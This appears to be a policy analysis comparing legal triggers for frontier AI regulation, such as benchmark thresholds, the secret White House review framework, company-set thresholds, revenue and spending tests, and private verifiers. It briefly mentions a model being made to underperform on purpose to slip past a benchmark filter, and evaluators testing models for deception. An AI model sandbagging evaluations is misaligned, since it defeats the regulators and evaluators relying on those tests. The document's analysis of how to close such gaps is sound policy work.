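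### No more than a year behind the best

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, which includes a model that outperforms every other model in wide use for at least 12 months. Neither definition names a benchmark, so both can outlast any single test. The Forum's also has the advantage that a rival's secret model cannot raise the threshold, because the comparison is only with models in wide use.

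However, coverage depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose the best model today scores 150 on some index and another scores 145. If the best score a year ago was 130, the second model is less than a year behind and the law covers it. If progress has been slow and the best score a year ago was 148, the second model is more than a year behind and the law leaves it out, although both models have the same scores as before. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

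They also point out that a specialised model can be dangerous in one area and still do badly on general benchmarks. They suggest having one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, where crossing any one would be enough. They offer the one-year definition mainly for research and policy discussion, and accept that proxies such as compute and revenue are often easier to administer.

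### Leaving the definition to an agency

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give the job of defining frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI would consult industry, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. A federal definition could also reduce differences between state laws, because California's Department of Technology must consider federal definitions in its annual review.

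This proposal specifies who should choose the test but not what the test should be. CAISI would have to choose benchmarks, weights and reference models, just as a European regulator would. It may also lack the staff to do so. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and that CAISI had substantially fewer resources.

A California ballot proposal would have created a new body for the purpose. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have decided each year which companies to regulate. A company would have come under its authority only by meeting three conditions:

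- it did substantial AI research and development in California;
- it was large enough by measures such as valuation, capital raised or expenditure;
- it developed or controlled systems above a capability threshold that the commission would define.

The commission could have replaced its capability test without going back to the voters. But because of the size condition, it could not have regulated a capable model from a company that was too small. The office expected the measure to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on the regulated companies. Legislators who want a capability threshold that keeps up with measurement should probably expect similar costs, because somebody has to design the tests, run them and defend the results in court.

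### The White House review framework

The federal government already has a capability trigger but has not published it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

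*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework for these reviews met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents. Sources briefed on the framework told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It may also be broader than the order, which measures only cyber capabilities, because a model that helps to make biological weapons would also pose a national security risk.

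The exclusion of open models is a bigger gap than the vague wording. A developer could take a model out of the definition by publishing its weights, but the model would be just as capable and could no longer be recalled. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

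The one benefit of secrecy is that a developer cannot train a model to stay just below a score it doesn't know. But the developer also cannot tell whether the framework covers its model without asking, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for publication. Open-source developers mostly did not see the text in advance. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things that remained unclear.

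Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, arguing that the reviews are voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches a similar conclusion.

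These events happened before the government finished the framework, so they are better evidence of the government's power over developers than of how the reviews work. They suggest that declining to take part would be risky for a company. If so, developers need a clear definition of a covered model almost as much as they would under a mandatory law.

### Thresholds that companies write

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer writes its own description of dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* is named for this approach, in which lawmakers trust companies to design their risk practices and empower government bodies to check the companies' claims. SB 53 applies to a company based on its compute and revenue, but the company's own thresholds determine when it must take the precautions it has promised, because the law requires it to follow its published framework.

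The California State Assembly analysis of September 2025 shows that the developer also controls another trigger. The developer's framework must explain how it determines when it has changed a model enough to require a new transparency report. Two companies could therefore make equally large updates, and only one might have to report.

Companies sometimes rewrite their thresholds, which does not alter what any model can do. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

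A developer's framework might require stronger security once a model can give expert-level help with pathogens. If tests show that a new model can, the developer could strengthen its security, or raise the threshold and release the model. SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve the justification. The transparency report is due by the time of release, so the public might read the assessment results several weeks before seeing the new threshold used to judge them.

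The EU's Code of Practice gives the regulator more information. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. The company must also record what changed in each new version of its framework and why, and give the AI Office access to that version within five business days. The office can look beyond the framework's wording, because the Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that raised a tier without good reason might therefore break the law even if it followed its own framework.

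Another drawback of enforcing a company's own promises is that it rewards vague ones. California can prove a violation much more easily against a developer that promises specific safeguards at a specific test score than against one that promises "appropriate" safeguards at a "severe" level of risk. Brundage and colleagues found that company frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well safeguards work.

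Even so, a law should not freeze these thresholds. OpenAI has had to retire saturated biology tests, and a framework that depended on those tests would soon be useless. California could let companies keep revising their thresholds and still close most of the loophole by requiring them to publish a revised threshold before releasing any model it affects.

### Revenue and spending tests

SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold applies to gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, according to JD Supra. Companies know this figure, auditors can check it, and splitting a business into subsidiaries does not reduce it.

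The test also takes effect slowly. If a developer's revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, the strictest duties would not apply until January 2028, when its model might already have been in wide use for a year. Some laboratories may have no revenue. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion, although it had no product on sale. The California ballot proposal would have handled such a company better, because it counted valuation and capital raised.

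Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, uses spending instead. It would apply to a developer that spends at least $100 million on computing for foundation models over 12 months, including at least $5 million on a single model. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers but not a large company that only experiments with small models, however much that company earns elsewhere.

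Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give sample wording for a broader spending test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The test covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an example and suggest that legislators could count only compute or combine several measures.

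Two invented companies show what these tests miss. A small laboratory has $20 million in revenue and spends $90 million a year on AI research, including $60 million on computing. Training its model takes 4 × 10^25 operations and costs about $40 million at $1.78 per chip-hour. The model is as good as the best models from a year ago. A telecommunications company has $30 billion in revenue, spends $1.2 billion on AI research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but dozens of other models outperform it.

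| Trigger | Small laboratory, strong model | Large firm, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier developer: over 10^26 operations | Not covered | Covered |
| California, strictest duties: also over $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Covered |
| Michigan bill: at least $100 million on computing | Not covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: over $1 billion on AI research | Not covered | Covered |
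| No more than a year behind the best model | Covered | Not covered |

If the aim is to find dangerous models, all the developer-based tests misclassify both companies. They do better if the aim is to match duties to resources, because the telecommunications company can easily afford a compliance department and the laboratory may not be able to. The revenue test in SB 53 serves only the second aim. It exempts some companies from duties but cannot impose duties on a developer whose models are all below the compute threshold.

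### The case for regulating the developer

Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to focus mainly on the developer. They compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can assess products one at a time, because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

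Several of their examples involve dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A foreign government could steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer could combine dozens of small models, each far below any compute threshold, into one system. A law that applied to the company could deal with all of these if its duties covered security and internal use as well as products.

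McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models makes the proposal more attractive, because a spending test would cover a company as large as Anthropic no matter how few operations its models needed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that capability triggers could discourage testing. If a dangerous test result brought burdensome duties, a developer would have a reason not to run the test, and the public now relies on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers. The argument is much more convincing for tests of biological or deceptive abilities, where a high score brings in few sales, than for general benchmarks, where developers use high scores to attract customers. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every company above a certain size to run the tests.

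They expect a spending test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the companies at the frontier change less quickly than the models. That is probably true of the leading companies, but the same budget buys more capability each year. If training efficiency triples annually and prices stay the same, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later. Companies well below the spending limit could then build models as capable as the ones that originally justified it. A spending test therefore still identifies the leading companies, but, like a compute threshold, it does not stay tied to a fixed level of danger.

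Developers could also avoid coverage under the sample wording. It refers to an "individual or entity" without mentioning affiliates, so a group could divide $1.2 billion of research among three subsidiaries spending $400 million each. It counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad, human-like abilities. A company could describe some of its work as improving a search engine, and an auditor would have to judge whether that was its real purpose. Legislators could fix the first problem by copying SB 53's rule on affiliates, but the second is harder to fix because the same engineers and chips often serve several products.

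### A cheap filter followed by a test

A two-stage trigger uses a cheap measure to choose which models need a closer look and then relies on an evaluation. The EU's compute presumption works roughly like this when a provider tries to rebut it. Compute alone has become an unreliable first stage, but a law could select a model if either its compute or its developer's spending was high enough. In an invented example, suppose the compute threshold selects 60 percent of dangerous models and the spending test selects 50 percent. If the two missed different models at random, together they would select

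1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80 percent.

If tests identify nine in ten of the dangerous models they examine, testing every model that exceeds either the compute or the spending threshold would find 72 percent of dangerous models, compared with 54 percent using compute alone. In practice the two thresholds would often miss the same models, such as the small laboratory's efficient model, which falls below both. If the spending threshold selected only models already selected by compute, the total would stay at 54 percent.

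Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a different kind of filter, made up of the cheapest benchmarks. A model that passed their cut-off on MMLU-Pro would go on to GPQA Diamond and MATH, and then to the remaining tests only if it reached 40 and 45 percent on those two, respectively. GPT-4o, with 48 and 50 percent, would reach the last stage. As a rough guide, they consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

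Costs that low weaken the common argument for compute thresholds that no legislature could require tests of every model. Requiring every start-up to run expensive trials with novices or teams of hackers would be impractical, but a $1,000 benchmark would be a trivial cost for a laboratory that had just spent $40 million on training. Screening models with such a benchmark would identify the small laboratory's model, which the compute and spending thresholds both miss.

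A benchmark filter would still miss a specialised model for designing toxins, and a developer could make a model underperform on purpose. The filter also comes too late for duties that must begin before training, such as protecting a model against theft. A legislature could base those duties on planned compute or spending, and use the benchmarks to decide which finished models need tests of dangerous ability before release. The benchmark stage could then change as evaluators developed better tests, while the compute or spending rule stayed the same so that developers knew in advance what to expect.

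### Private verifiers

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify that AI models and applications met safety standards. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. These organisations could have updated their tests much faster than the Legislature could amend a statute.

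SB 813 would have been a poor way to find dangerous models because certification would have been voluntary. Careful companies would have applied, but a reckless one could have skipped certification and accepted the legal risk. Independent verifiers would be more useful as the second stage of a compulsory trigger, reviewing the developers that an initial filter selected.

Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, audits can turn into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also think having insurers or regulators pay auditors deserves particular attention.

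The shortage of evaluators is the more immediate limit. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this shortage by requiring outside evaluations only to the extent that a company can find qualified evaluators. A law that required independent verification of every model above a low threshold would soon create a queue, and legislators would have to choose between delaying releases and accepting quicker, weaker tests.

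### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Valid after tests change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Only by forecast | Yes, with access to the model | No, a developer can lower a score | Only with new benchmarks and weights |
| No more than a year behind the best | Only by forecast | Yes, if evaluators agree on the benchmarks | No, for the same reason | Yes, but coverage depends on the pace of progress |
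| Definition kept by CAISI | Depends on the definition | Yes, if CAISI publishes its method | Depends on the tests | Yes, if CAISI has the staff to update it |
| White House framework | No | No, the tests are classified | Secret tests help, but publishing the weights avoids it | Yes, officials can change the threshold |
| Company's own thresholds | The threshold is known, but not whether the model will reach it | Partly, from published reports | No, the company can rewrite them | Yes |
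| Revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Fairly, if affiliates count | Yes, but it does not measure ability |
| Spending on AI | Yes, from the budget | With an audit | Partly, because companies can relabel research | Yes, but the same budget buys more ability each year |
| Compute or spending filter, then tests | The filter is, the test result is not | Yes, with records and access to the model | Partly, since a model can stay below the filter | Yes, the tests can change separately |
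| Voluntary certification under SB 813 | No | Depends on what verifiers publish | No, a developer can decline or shop around | Yes, verifiers can update their tests |
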